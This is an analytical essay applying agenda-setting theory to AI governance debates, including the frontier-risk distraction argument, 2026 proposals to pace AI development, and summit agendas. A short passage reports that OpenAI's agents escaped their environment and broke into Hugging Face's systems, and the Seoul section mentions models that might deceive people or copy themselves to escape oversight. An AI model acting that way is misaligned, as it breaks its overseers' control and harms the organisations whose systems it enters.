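The model assumes that the setter knows what the voters want, everyone votes, there is only one vote, and no rival can make an offer. In a later essay, *The Setter Model* (2012), Rosenthal wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. If the median member could refuse 70 and wait for a better proposal, the setter would have to offer something closer to 40.

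### Keeping the question closed

Now suppose the setter wants 15, close to the status quo of 10, while the median member still wants 40. If members may amend proposals, anything the setter introduces will end up at 40, which is 25 points from the setter's ideal, while the status quo is only 5 points away. The setter therefore introduces nothing, which is gatekeeping. If members may not amend, the setter proposes 15, and the median member accepts because 15 is a little better than 10.

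Here the right to amend leaves the median member with 10 instead of the 15 they could have had, even though it appears to protect them. With amendments allowed, a setter would open the question only if their ideal were above 25, halfway between 10 and 40.

In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, Shepsle and Weingast (1987) cite Denzau and Mackay (1983) on the danger that a committee of the US Congress brings out a bill and then gets "rolled" by amendments. They argue that committees are powerful all the same, mainly because they get a second chance at the end. Members of the original committee usually negotiate the final text with the other chamber, and they can let the bill die if they dislike the amended version.

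In the example, a setter with a veto at the end can safely open the question. The setter would accept anything from 10 to 20, so the other members amend the proposal to just under 20.

| Rule | What the setter does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amendments allowed | Keeps the question closed | 10 |
| No amendments | Proposes 15 | 15 |
| Amendments allowed, but the setter can veto the final text | Opens the question | Just under 20 |

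Both the setter and the median member do better with the veto than with gatekeeping under open amendments. Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel (2005) reached the same conclusion in *Gatekeeping*, using a more general model, and asked why any organization would give someone a gatekeeping right. Their survey of governmental institutions suggested that written gatekeeping rights are rare or nonexistent.

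Gatekeeping can still be common in practice. Cox and McCubbins, in *Setting the Agenda*, list some ways the majority party in the US House of Representatives stops bills: a chair schedules no hearing, a committee declines to report the bill, or the speaker delays it. Members could appeal against each of these, but appeals usually take so much effort that the delay works. Someone who looks only for a formal right to exclude a subject will therefore miss most gatekeeping.

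Cox and McCubbins also show how much a party can achieve just by keeping proposals from a vote, a power political scientists call negative agenda control. Suppose a legislature has four policies, at 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a scale from left to right, and its median member wants 50 on each. If all four come to a vote, they all move to 50. If a left-wing majority party blocks every move to the right, the policies at 20 and 40 stay put, and those at 60 and 80 move to 50. The average falls from 50 to 40, although the median member won every vote and the party put no pressure on anyone. Cox and McCubbins admit that a similar example of their own overstates the effect, because even a left-wing party would want to move some extreme policies to the right. But the example still shows why a researcher can't judge a body's politics from its votes alone.

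In theory, parties whose members disagree should rely more on blocking proposals, because members who don't trust each other's proposals will want vetoes. If the same holds for governments, those in AI forums with a very mixed membership should find it easier to keep subjects off the agenda than to add them.

### Heresthetic, and how common cycles are

The political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for arranging a choice so that one wins without persuading anybody. Someone who uses it changes the order of votes, votes strategically, or adds or removes an issue, rather than using rhetoric to change what people want.

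Adding an issue can be the most powerful of these. When the vote is only on strictness, no proposal beats 40. But if the setter ties strictness to a second issue, such as money for computing in poorer countries, some combination of the two can usually beat it. Ali and colleagues note that a setter may gain even from adding an issue that is already settled the way the setter likes. Opponents of the Populists added an issue when they revived the quarrel between North and South, an early example of what was later called heresthetic.

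Riker concluded from McKelvey's theorem and similar results that the outcome of a vote may reflect who managed the agenda more than what the voters wanted. Critics have replied in several ways.

One reply is that people often share a rough picture of the alternatives, even when they disagree about which is best. The cycle between F, H and A can occur only if every option is some bloc's last choice. Suppose bloc 1 changes its ranking from F > H > A to F > A > H, so that nobody puts the adoption program last. A now beats both F and H, and wins in any voting order if the blocs vote sincerely. With three options, a forum can avoid the cycle without agreeing on its priorities, as long as there is one option that no bloc ranks last.

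Another reply, associated with Shepsle and Weingast, is that institutions restrict which proposals members can compare. If a committee votes on strictness and money separately, and forbids proposals that change both, it will settle on the median member's position on each. This makes outcomes stable but gives power to whoever divides the subject into issues, because a different division can produce a different result.

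In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie re-examined the historical cases in which Riker had found cycles and manipulation, and argued that Riker had generally misread what the participants wanted. This weakens the claim that cycles are common in real politics. It does not affect McKelvey's theorem, which is about what can happen under certain conditions.

If Mackie is right, the order of votes matters less often than Riker thought. Take-it-or-leave-it offers and gatekeeping work even when options fall on a single scale and there are no cycles, so they are better guides to agenda control in most committees.

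### Consensus rules

Many international bodies don't vote by majority. They adopt a text if no member objects, which gives every member a veto.

Cycles disappear when a group requires a large enough majority. Miller reports a theorem by Joseph Greenberg that some proposal is sure to be unbeaten if the required majority is larger than m/(m + 1) of the votes, where m is the number of dimensions on the policy map. That is more than two-thirds with two dimensions and more than three-quarters with three. Under unanimity, a proposal is unbeaten whenever any change would make at least one member worse off. There are usually many such proposals, and a group that starts from one of them will stay there.

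The setter model still applies under consensus, but the most reluctant member takes the place of the median. Suppose the status quo is 10 and five members want 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90. Under majority rule, the member at 90 could get 70 as setter. Under consensus, the member at 20 will accept nothing above 30, so the setter gets 30. If that member wanted 10 instead of 20, they would be content with the status quo and could block any change, even if the other four all wanted much stricter rules.

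A consensus rule can also defeat all three of F, H and A. Suppose each bloc would rather have no text than its last choice. Bloc 2 then blocks F, bloc 3 blocks H and bloc 1 blocks A. The blocs might still agree on a package with a little of each, which may be one reason consensus documents tend to cover every party's subject but contain few firm commitments.

The veto can apply to the agenda as well as to the final text. Where members have to adopt the agenda by consensus, as in UN talks on autonomous weapons, one government can keep a question from coming up. It doesn't need to hold the chair or have allies, although it may lose some goodwill by objecting alone.

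### Forums that rarely vote

Some voting theory applies to AI summits and expert panels, even though they seldom vote on competing proposals and most of their texts are not binding.

Whoever writes the first draft has power much like that of the agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model. If a summit's host circulates a declaration and leaves little time for changes, the other governments face something close to a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If they refuse, the summit ends without their signature, so a government that cares about being seen to cooperate will accept a draft it dislikes. But a government can't block the declaration by refusing to sign, since the host can publish it with fewer names. How much the host should concede for each additional signature depends on which governments it most wants on the list. A small drafting group on a standards committee has a similar advantage over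 members who see the text late.

The argument about deadlines also applies here, for a related reason. A delegate who objects on the last afternoon risks leaving everyone without a text, while the same objection a month earlier would only mean another draft. Whoever decides when the text goes out can therefore make objecting riskier by sending it late.

A gatekeeper can block a subject without a vote by leaving it off the program. In models of gatekeeping, nobody else can take the subject up, but AI forums overlap. If a summit's organizers leave military AI off the program, governments can raise it at the UN. The omission then preserves the status quo only if the UN can't act on the subject either.

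The results about the order of votes apply to summits only by analogy, because nobody at a summit holds a vote between F and H and then between the winner and A. Putting a subject first on the program may still help it, because ministers leave early and the last session often runs short of time. That effect would come from limited attention, and McKelvey's theorem gives no reason to expect it.

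## Shaping what counts as a problem: attention, framing and the dispute over distraction

Voting rules affect only questions that have already reached a decision-making body. Before that, people have to notice a condition, see it as a problem, and decide that officials should do something about it. Most troubles never get that far, often without anyone trying to keep them off the agenda.

### How issues gain and lose attention

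*Agenda Building as a Comparative Political Process* (1976), by Roger Cobb, Jennie-Keith Ross and Marc Howard Ross, traced four steps by which an issue moves from Cobb and Elder's broad list of public controversies to the list an institution has scheduled. Somebody voices a grievance, somebody turns it into a specific demand, more people come to care about it, and an official body takes it up. Different people can take each step, so the demand may be written by a different group from the one that first complained.

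John Kingdon wanted to know why officials suddenly take up an idea they have ignored for years. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three streams that run more or less separately:

- problems, which officials notice through disasters, statistics and complaints
- policies, meaning the proposals that specialists refine, often long before anyone asks for them
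- politics, such as elections, the public mood and changes of staff

When the streams meet, a "policy window" opens for a while, and people who have been waiting with a proposal can attach it to the problem. Windows are easy to identify afterwards but hard to predict, so the account works better as a description than as a testable theory. Kingdon also found that presidents, their appointees and prominent members of Congress had the most influence over which subjects came up, while less visible people, such as researchers, civil servants and congressional staff, had more influence over the options officials considered.

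Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), studied how a settled issue becomes contested. In the 1950s, Americans mostly heard about civilian nuclear power as a source of cheap energy, and a small group around the Atomic Energy Commission and one congressional committee made nearly all the decisions. Opponents later drew attention to accidents and waste, and took the issue to courts, state governments and other congressional committees. More bad news emerged from each new venue, which led others to take up the issue. By the end of the 1970s, the group had lost control and utilities had stopped ordering reactors, though rising costs and weak demand for electricity also discouraged orders.

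The British government similarly linked framing and venue when it treated AI-made abuse images as a matter of crime and kept them with its security institute, while leaving bias to other parts of the department.

### Shaping what people want

Lukes thought that power could work even earlier, by preventing grievances from forming. In his third dimension of power, A gets B to want what suits A. An investigator will then find no suppressed petition or frightened committee member, only people who seem content. Since they may really be content, the investigator needs evidence that can distinguish real contentment from contentment that A has produced.

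John Gaventa made the best-known attempt in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), a study of the Clear Fork Valley on the Tennessee-Kentucky border. A British-owned company bought most of the valley's land in the late nineteenth century. The residents stayed poor despite the valuable coal around them, and for long periods they hardly protested. Gaventa argued that the company had won the early conflicts outright because it controlled jobs and housing, and that people who kept losing eventually stopped making demands. He found a similar pattern in the miners' union, where local members backed the incumbent leadership against reformers in the 1969 and 1972 elections.

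His main evidence was a comparison over time. Residents of the valley began to complain about land ownership, low taxes on the company and strip mining when the pressure on them eased in the 1970s and organizers brought outside help. If they had been content before, they probably would not have complained so readily once it was safer.

But this also suggests a simpler explanation, that the residents had the grievances all along and kept them to themselves. James Scott argued in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) that dependent people often understand their position well but stay silent in public because protest is dangerous. In that case, Gaventa's valley is an example of anticipated reaction, and nobody had to shape the residents' wants.

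There is also a moral objection to claiming that contented people have been misled, because an analyst who does so overrules their own account of what they want and may be substituting the analyst's politics for theirs. Lukes originally defined power by its harm to people's interests, and he counted as real interests what they would choose if they were free of the power in question. Nobody can observe that choice directly. Lukes later accepted that people have many interests, which can conflict, and this makes overruling them even harder to justify. Gaventa's method offers some protection because it relies on the people concerned saying something different when they are freer to speak.

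### The argument that frontier risk distracts

The charge that talk of frontier risk distracts from present harms rests on three premises:

1. Attention is scarce.
2. Whatever attention frontier risk gains, present harms lose.
3. The people who promote the frontier framing benefit from it.

In 2023, the editors of *Nature* brought the argument to a wide audience with an editorial, telling people in its title to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". In this debate, existential risk mostly means human extinction, so it is narrower than frontier risk. Following the editors' advice would itself take a subject off the agenda, and the critics would need to defend that on the merits.

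*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) collects critics' arguments about who benefits from talk of extinction. They argue that such talk makes a company's products sound powerful, which helps it attract publicity and investment, and that it gives executives and technologists a leading place in discussions of regulation. It also lets a company call for rules on hypothetical future systems while avoiding rules on the ones it sells, and it draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. Academics and campaigners who sincerely fear catastrophe may therefore help companies without meaning to.

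The point about rules on future systems seems the strongest, because it describes how the loss would happen. If a law covers only models above some level of capability, a welfare office can keep using a crude algorithm that wrongly cuts people's benefits. Officials who have just passed such a law may also feel they have dealt with AI.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assessed the distraction argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and found it largely unsupported. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Uuk and his co-authors think ChatGPT explains the rise in both investment and fear, and that executives were prominent in policy debates long before anyone discussed extinction. They also argue that industries with something to hide, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played risks down, and that exaggerating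 risks would be an odd way to avoid regulation because it tends to make politicians want more of it.

They also cite what politicians did. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, partly because he thought it overlooked smaller systems. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Search interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while fear of extinction spread, and organizations working on AI ethics kept receiving funding.

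This evidence shows that officials can deal with both subjects, but not that they dealt with present harms as much as they would have if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some tradeoffs are likely. For example, someone worried about current models might fund the removal of bias from training data, which someone worried about extinction might think useless.

The premise that companies benefit supports the distraction argument less than critics often suppose. A company can profit from a fear it did nothing to spread, and the fear may still be justified. Evidence that a company benefits is a reason to examine its proposals closely, but the distraction argument depends on whether present harms actually lose attention.

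### What the experiments found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct test, three online survey experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their topic would differ between groups.

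Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines affected those ratings. The values in the last column are adjusted for the large number of tests, and those below 0.05 are conventionally considered significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
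|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
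| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading headlines about extinction made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing it. Their ratings for immediate risks mostly rose slightly or stayed the same, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those risks. In every group, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

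The exception is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which is the largest change in the table and only just misses significance. Anyone who cites the paper as proof that distraction never happens should mention this drop. It did not recur in Study 3, which was larger and had every participant rate all the statements instead of one chosen at random. The unadjusted P value of 0.45 in Study 3 implies that the true effect there probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A small loss of concern therefore remains possible, but a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely.

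Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news. Rating scales also don't force a choice, since a participant can give both extinction and bias nine out of ten. And because the control group read nothing, the experiments measure how reading a story about extinction affects people, but not the effect of losing a story about bias, which a newspaper can drop to make room for one about extinction.

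Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organizations, tested messages about AI. They concluded that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization, while concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, the frontier framing does not capture public attention very well, which also fits badly with the distraction argument.

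They attribute the public's indifference partly to people's reluctance to think about death and their poor grasp of exponential growth. This may be right, but it treats people's stated priorities as a mistake for experts to explain, which is close to what critics of Lukes objected to. A critic who says that science fiction has dazzled the public does the same from the other side of the dispute. The experiments suggest that most people worry more about present harms and keep worrying about them after reading about extinction, so both groups can take the public's stated priorities at face value.

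### Why opinion polls do not settle what officials do

Concerns about AI might compete for a government's attention even if they don't compete for the public's, because a person can worry about two things at once, while a committee can hold only one hearing at a time and a ministry may have only six people working on AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises this reservation about Hoes and Gilardi's result, noting that it leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The same review reports an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible.

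Researchers could test this by counting hearings, staff and money, but they would need to compare totals as well as shares. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings on AI in one year, eight on present harms and two on frontier risk. If it holds twenty the next year, still with eight on present harms, their share falls from 80 percent to 40 but the number of hearings they get is unchanged. If it instead holds ten again and gives five to frontier risk, present harms lose three hearings.

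Even the first result isn't conclusive, because the committee might have held twelve hearings on present harms without the new interest in frontier risk. Crenson found that some local issues helped each other while others hindered each other, which is a good reason not to assume either that frontier risk crowds out present harms or that it doesn't. Crowding out is most likely where the number of places is fixed, as on the program of a two-day summit.

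Framing can also narrow a body's choices without taking time from another subject. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three texts: one by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster AI development; and one by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on harms to marginalized communities. They argue that the first outlook leads to centralized control, the second leads to rejecting regulation, and some scholars in the third tradition come to see reform as futile. They studied only these texts, so they can show what the ideas imply but not whether officials adopted them.

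### How slowing AI got onto the agenda

In 2026 the demand for a pause in AI development, which governments had mostly ignored for three years, reached the White House. The Future of Life Institute had called in 2023 for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to sign. The heads of all the major companies signed another statement that year, which described extinction as a risk but asked for no restrictions. In 2025 the institute called for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories, but no leader of an AI company had signed as of that October.

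In late July 2026, employees of the companies published a statement of their own, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at its release, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more people signed afterwards. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, because its competitors would not.

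The signatories asked Washington only to back international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that this was not a call to stop or pause. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", and John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped that companies would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

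Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that recent government action might be the reason. That summer, Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. The government was already slowing some releases when the companies' employees asked it for help with pacing.

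Two later events fit Kingdon's problem stream. In August, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its development work in response. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

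Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the break-in as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-level access inside every frontier company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first. Amodei wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that extra time had become worth having because researchers could learn much more from current models.

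Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed the Anthropic CEO's call for a slowdown, Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. One of the July signatories commented that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already supported having the ability to slow down.

At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what they called super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies had been heard, but the terms as Basu summarizes them don't seem to call for a slowdown.

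*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further in November and outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait immediately and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

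### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, used the term "regulatory capture" about the November plan, meaning that companies bend the rules that are supposed to restrain them (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). He had been making related complaints since September. He suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the Anthropic researcher's resignation that helped set off the new interest in reform (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). He also said that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

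Sacks also asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down, a challenge that Bolt (2026) enthusiastically took up in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. The July signatories had already answered that a company that slows down alone falls behind. Amodei's answer was that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support. Anthropic's waiting period and its training delay show that a company can take some steps without permission, though 14 days is much less than Amodei wants the law to require.

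His most specific complaint was about a proposal to set the threshold for safety rules at 10²⁵ computing operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put this at about a hundredth of the computing associated with the leading models, low enough to burden smaller developers and help their richer rivals. The worry is reasonable, because the same audit takes a bigger share of a small company's budget. But Congress could address it by raising the threshold, so it is a better argument against a particular number than against pacing.

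Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, suspects the companies for nearly the opposite reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all the September proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to go public. Its rivals would have to undergo testing that it already did. He expects that evaluators working at its offices for a fraction of its employees' pay would soon apply for jobs there, and that without the threat of fines they would end up like Enron's auditors. Sacks wanted developers to handle safety themselves, which Karpf thinks the government should not allow.

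Amodei's own text partly supports both of them. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An arrangement that slows every company equally also keeps the leader in front. But Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. A law on the same pattern would burden the leading companies most and leave followers free to catch up, which would be unusual for regulatory capture.

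### Who opened the question, and who chose its terms

Campaigners, not the companies, had put the question of slowing AI to the public by 2023, when most company leaders would not join them. Company support may have moved the question from the public agenda to the formal one, since the accord came two months after the employees' statement. But the new capabilities, the break-in at Hugging Face and the government's own restrictions on models all came in the same few months, so nobody can say with confidence what the White House would have done if the companies had kept quiet.

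The case that they chose the terms of the debate is stronger. Campaigners asked for a pause and then for a moratorium. The employees asked for tools, and Amodei asked for limits on speed but dismissed stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons, which included the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, may be good ones. Still, a debate about how many days a company should wait leaves out whether it should build the next model at all. In Kingdon's terms, company leaders acted as the specialists who supply the options, and they were also prominent enough to help put the subject on the agenda.

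Other remedies have received less attention. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, on how much more aggressively the commission could hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. This would not require agreement on the speed of research. The statistician Olle Häggström wants the companies to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the race to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the 14-day wait amounts to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85.

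Campaigners who agree with Häggström have to decide whether to support a 60-day wait anyway. It would be stricter than anything companies now promise, and the evaluators might find something alarming enough to justify a halt. But if Romer and Rosenthal's model applies, members of Congress who would have voted for a moratorium over no rule might decide that 60 days is enough.

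## The host's control of the program at AI summits

The host of an AI summit has more control over it than the hosts of most international meetings have over theirs. Treaty talks have rules of procedure that a delegate can cite against the chair, but the AI summits have no such rules. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, point out that the series has no secretariat, no coordinating body and no transparent process for choosing the next host. Each new host can start the agenda over. Other governments can stay away or refuse to sign, but by then the host has usually settled what the meeting is about.

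### What a host decides

The host of an AI summit chooses its title. Britain called its 2023 summit the AI Safety Summit, and France called its 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. Anne Bouverot, the French president's envoy for AI, explained the change in an interview quoted in *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025). She said that talk of safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and holds people back. After two summits, the organizers also wanted to show that they were not just meeting for the sake of it.

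A summit's themes matter more than its title, because a subject outside them gets no session and ministers don't have to prepare a position on it. The guest list determines who is there to object to what the themes leave out.

The host's choice of dates and rooms affects who gets heard. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 overlapped with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, objected that this kept important people away, as Alanoca and Okolo (2026) report in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* She was speaking on a panel that the organizers had scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a distant room. Debnam's distinction between covert control and general bias applies here, since the organizers may not have meant to exclude anyone.

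The host also manages the drafting of the declaration, though other governments usually get some say. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives a timetable for the Paris summit. The European Commission showed drafts to the EU's member governments on January 14, 21 and 31, took written comments, and submitted a revised final version on February 4, six days before the summit opened. This was better than presenting them with a final text on the last afternoon, but France had chosen the subject of the text months before they could comment.

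The host decides which sessions the heads of government attend. They stay for a few hours, and ministers and officials handle the subjects that come up while they are away.

| Summit | What the host put first | Missing or marginal | Who signed | Refusals and reservations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse of frontier AI and loss of control over it | Simpler algorithms already in use; military AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None among the countries present |
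| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity together | Binding rules | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join their statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation, trust and global governance | Loss of control; thresholds for severe risk | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China and India | The US and the UK refused |
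| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI, sovereignty and adoption | Human rights; the role of the UN | More than 90 countries, including the US and China | Brazil signed, reportedly with reluctance |

### Bletchley Park

The British government set out the scope of its summit in an introduction for participants, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). It chose two categories of risk from frontier AI: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. It left out misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation, which it said existing international processes and national governments were best placed to address. Its examples included the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7's Hiroshima process and its own white paper on regulation.

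The people the UK government consulted had little chance to change the summit's agenda. The government published the summit's five objectives on September 4 and began formal consultation the same month. The prime minister's two representatives opened discussions with other countries and leading AI companies, while the technology secretary held a roundtable for civil society groups. According to the government's summary, participants in the official pre-summit events broadly accepted the focus on frontier risk but also raised deepfakes, disinformation and the use of AI in practices that were already harmful.

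The program was slightly broader than the stated scope. The UK government planned eight roundtables for the first day, four on risks and four on what developers, governments, international bodies and scientists should do. One covered election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality, but its title limited it to the integration of frontier AI into society. That excluded simpler systems, however many people they hurt, such as a crude formula that flags welfare claimants as likely frauds.

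Two days before the summit opened, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak received an open letter from more than 100 organizations and experts, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union confederations from Britain, the United States and Europe. In the letter, reproduced in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), the signatories described a closed-door event preoccupied with remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted the summit to consider people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode.

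The letter objected to both the guest list and the subject, and a host can change the guest list without changing the subject. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, signed the letter, and its executive director, Amba Kak, attended both days. In Kak (2023), *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, she told government leaders and company executives that they risked entrenching the dominance of a handful of firms. Kak had better access than most ministers, but the program still had no session on the concentration of power.

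Some guests agreed with the critics outside. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, compared the companies reporting on their safety policies to schoolchildren marking their own homework. She wanted trade unions, workers and more people from the Global South at future summits, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*. Journalists had to rely on such remarks because the organizers kept them out of the roundtables.

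The host's own account, the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), records that participants disagreed over which risks should come first and that many wanted to tackle present and future risks at the same time. It also lists bolder ideas that participants agreed to take up again in South Korea and France. These included turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law and treating some models as dangerous until their developers had proved them safe. The summary includes military AI among the risks noted, though it "was not the main subject of discussion".

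All 28 countries present agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). One paragraph affirms the urgency of dealing with bias, privacy and fairness, but the specific work plan covers only building a shared scientific understanding of frontier risk and developing policies to match. The practical results had the same focus. Governments backed a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and on the second day a smaller group agreed that states should test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the members of that group as ten countries, the EU and the leaders of companies such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. China, which had joined the declaration the day before, is not listed.

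### Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the next meeting and called it the AI Seoul Summit, so the title no longer included "safety" by the time France took over. Safety remained one of three official goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity.

The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows how the hosts divided the time. In the leaders' session, a limited number of participants reported on their work since Bletchley. The ministers then had one session on AI safety and another on "sustainability and resilience", which covered energy, jobs, disinformation and bias. The subjects in the open letter, which had previously taken up one roundtable in eight, now took up half of the ministers' program, at least on paper.

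The guest list still had two tiers. The ten countries whose leaders signed the Seoul Declaration were the same ten that had joined the smaller group on Bletchley's second day, and none was from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Twenty-seven countries backed the ministers' statement, including India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Chile and Mexico. China sent a representative to the ministers' meeting but did not join the statement, as MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

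The ministers' most specific promise concerned thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would be severe unless somebody reduced them. The text, reprinted in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), gives examples: a model might help non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons, or escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The signatories, which included France, planned to work on these thresholds with companies, researchers and civil society, and had the "ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France.

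### Paris

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that by July, two months later, France had "deprioritized" these risks in favor of its own vision of AI governance. Its program had five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance. The agenda did not mention the risk of an AI system escaping human control, and Bouverot told an interviewer that there was no evidence of that risk yet.

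France consulted far more people than Britain had. According to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), more than 800 participants met regularly in contact groups from the summer of 2024, and about 30 countries and international institutions sat on a steering committee. India co-chaired the summit. The first day was a forum for officials, businesses, researchers, artists and campaigners, and the heads of state met on the second. Hickok and colleagues found that the working groups varied in their impact and that civil society was given limited access to the main summit.

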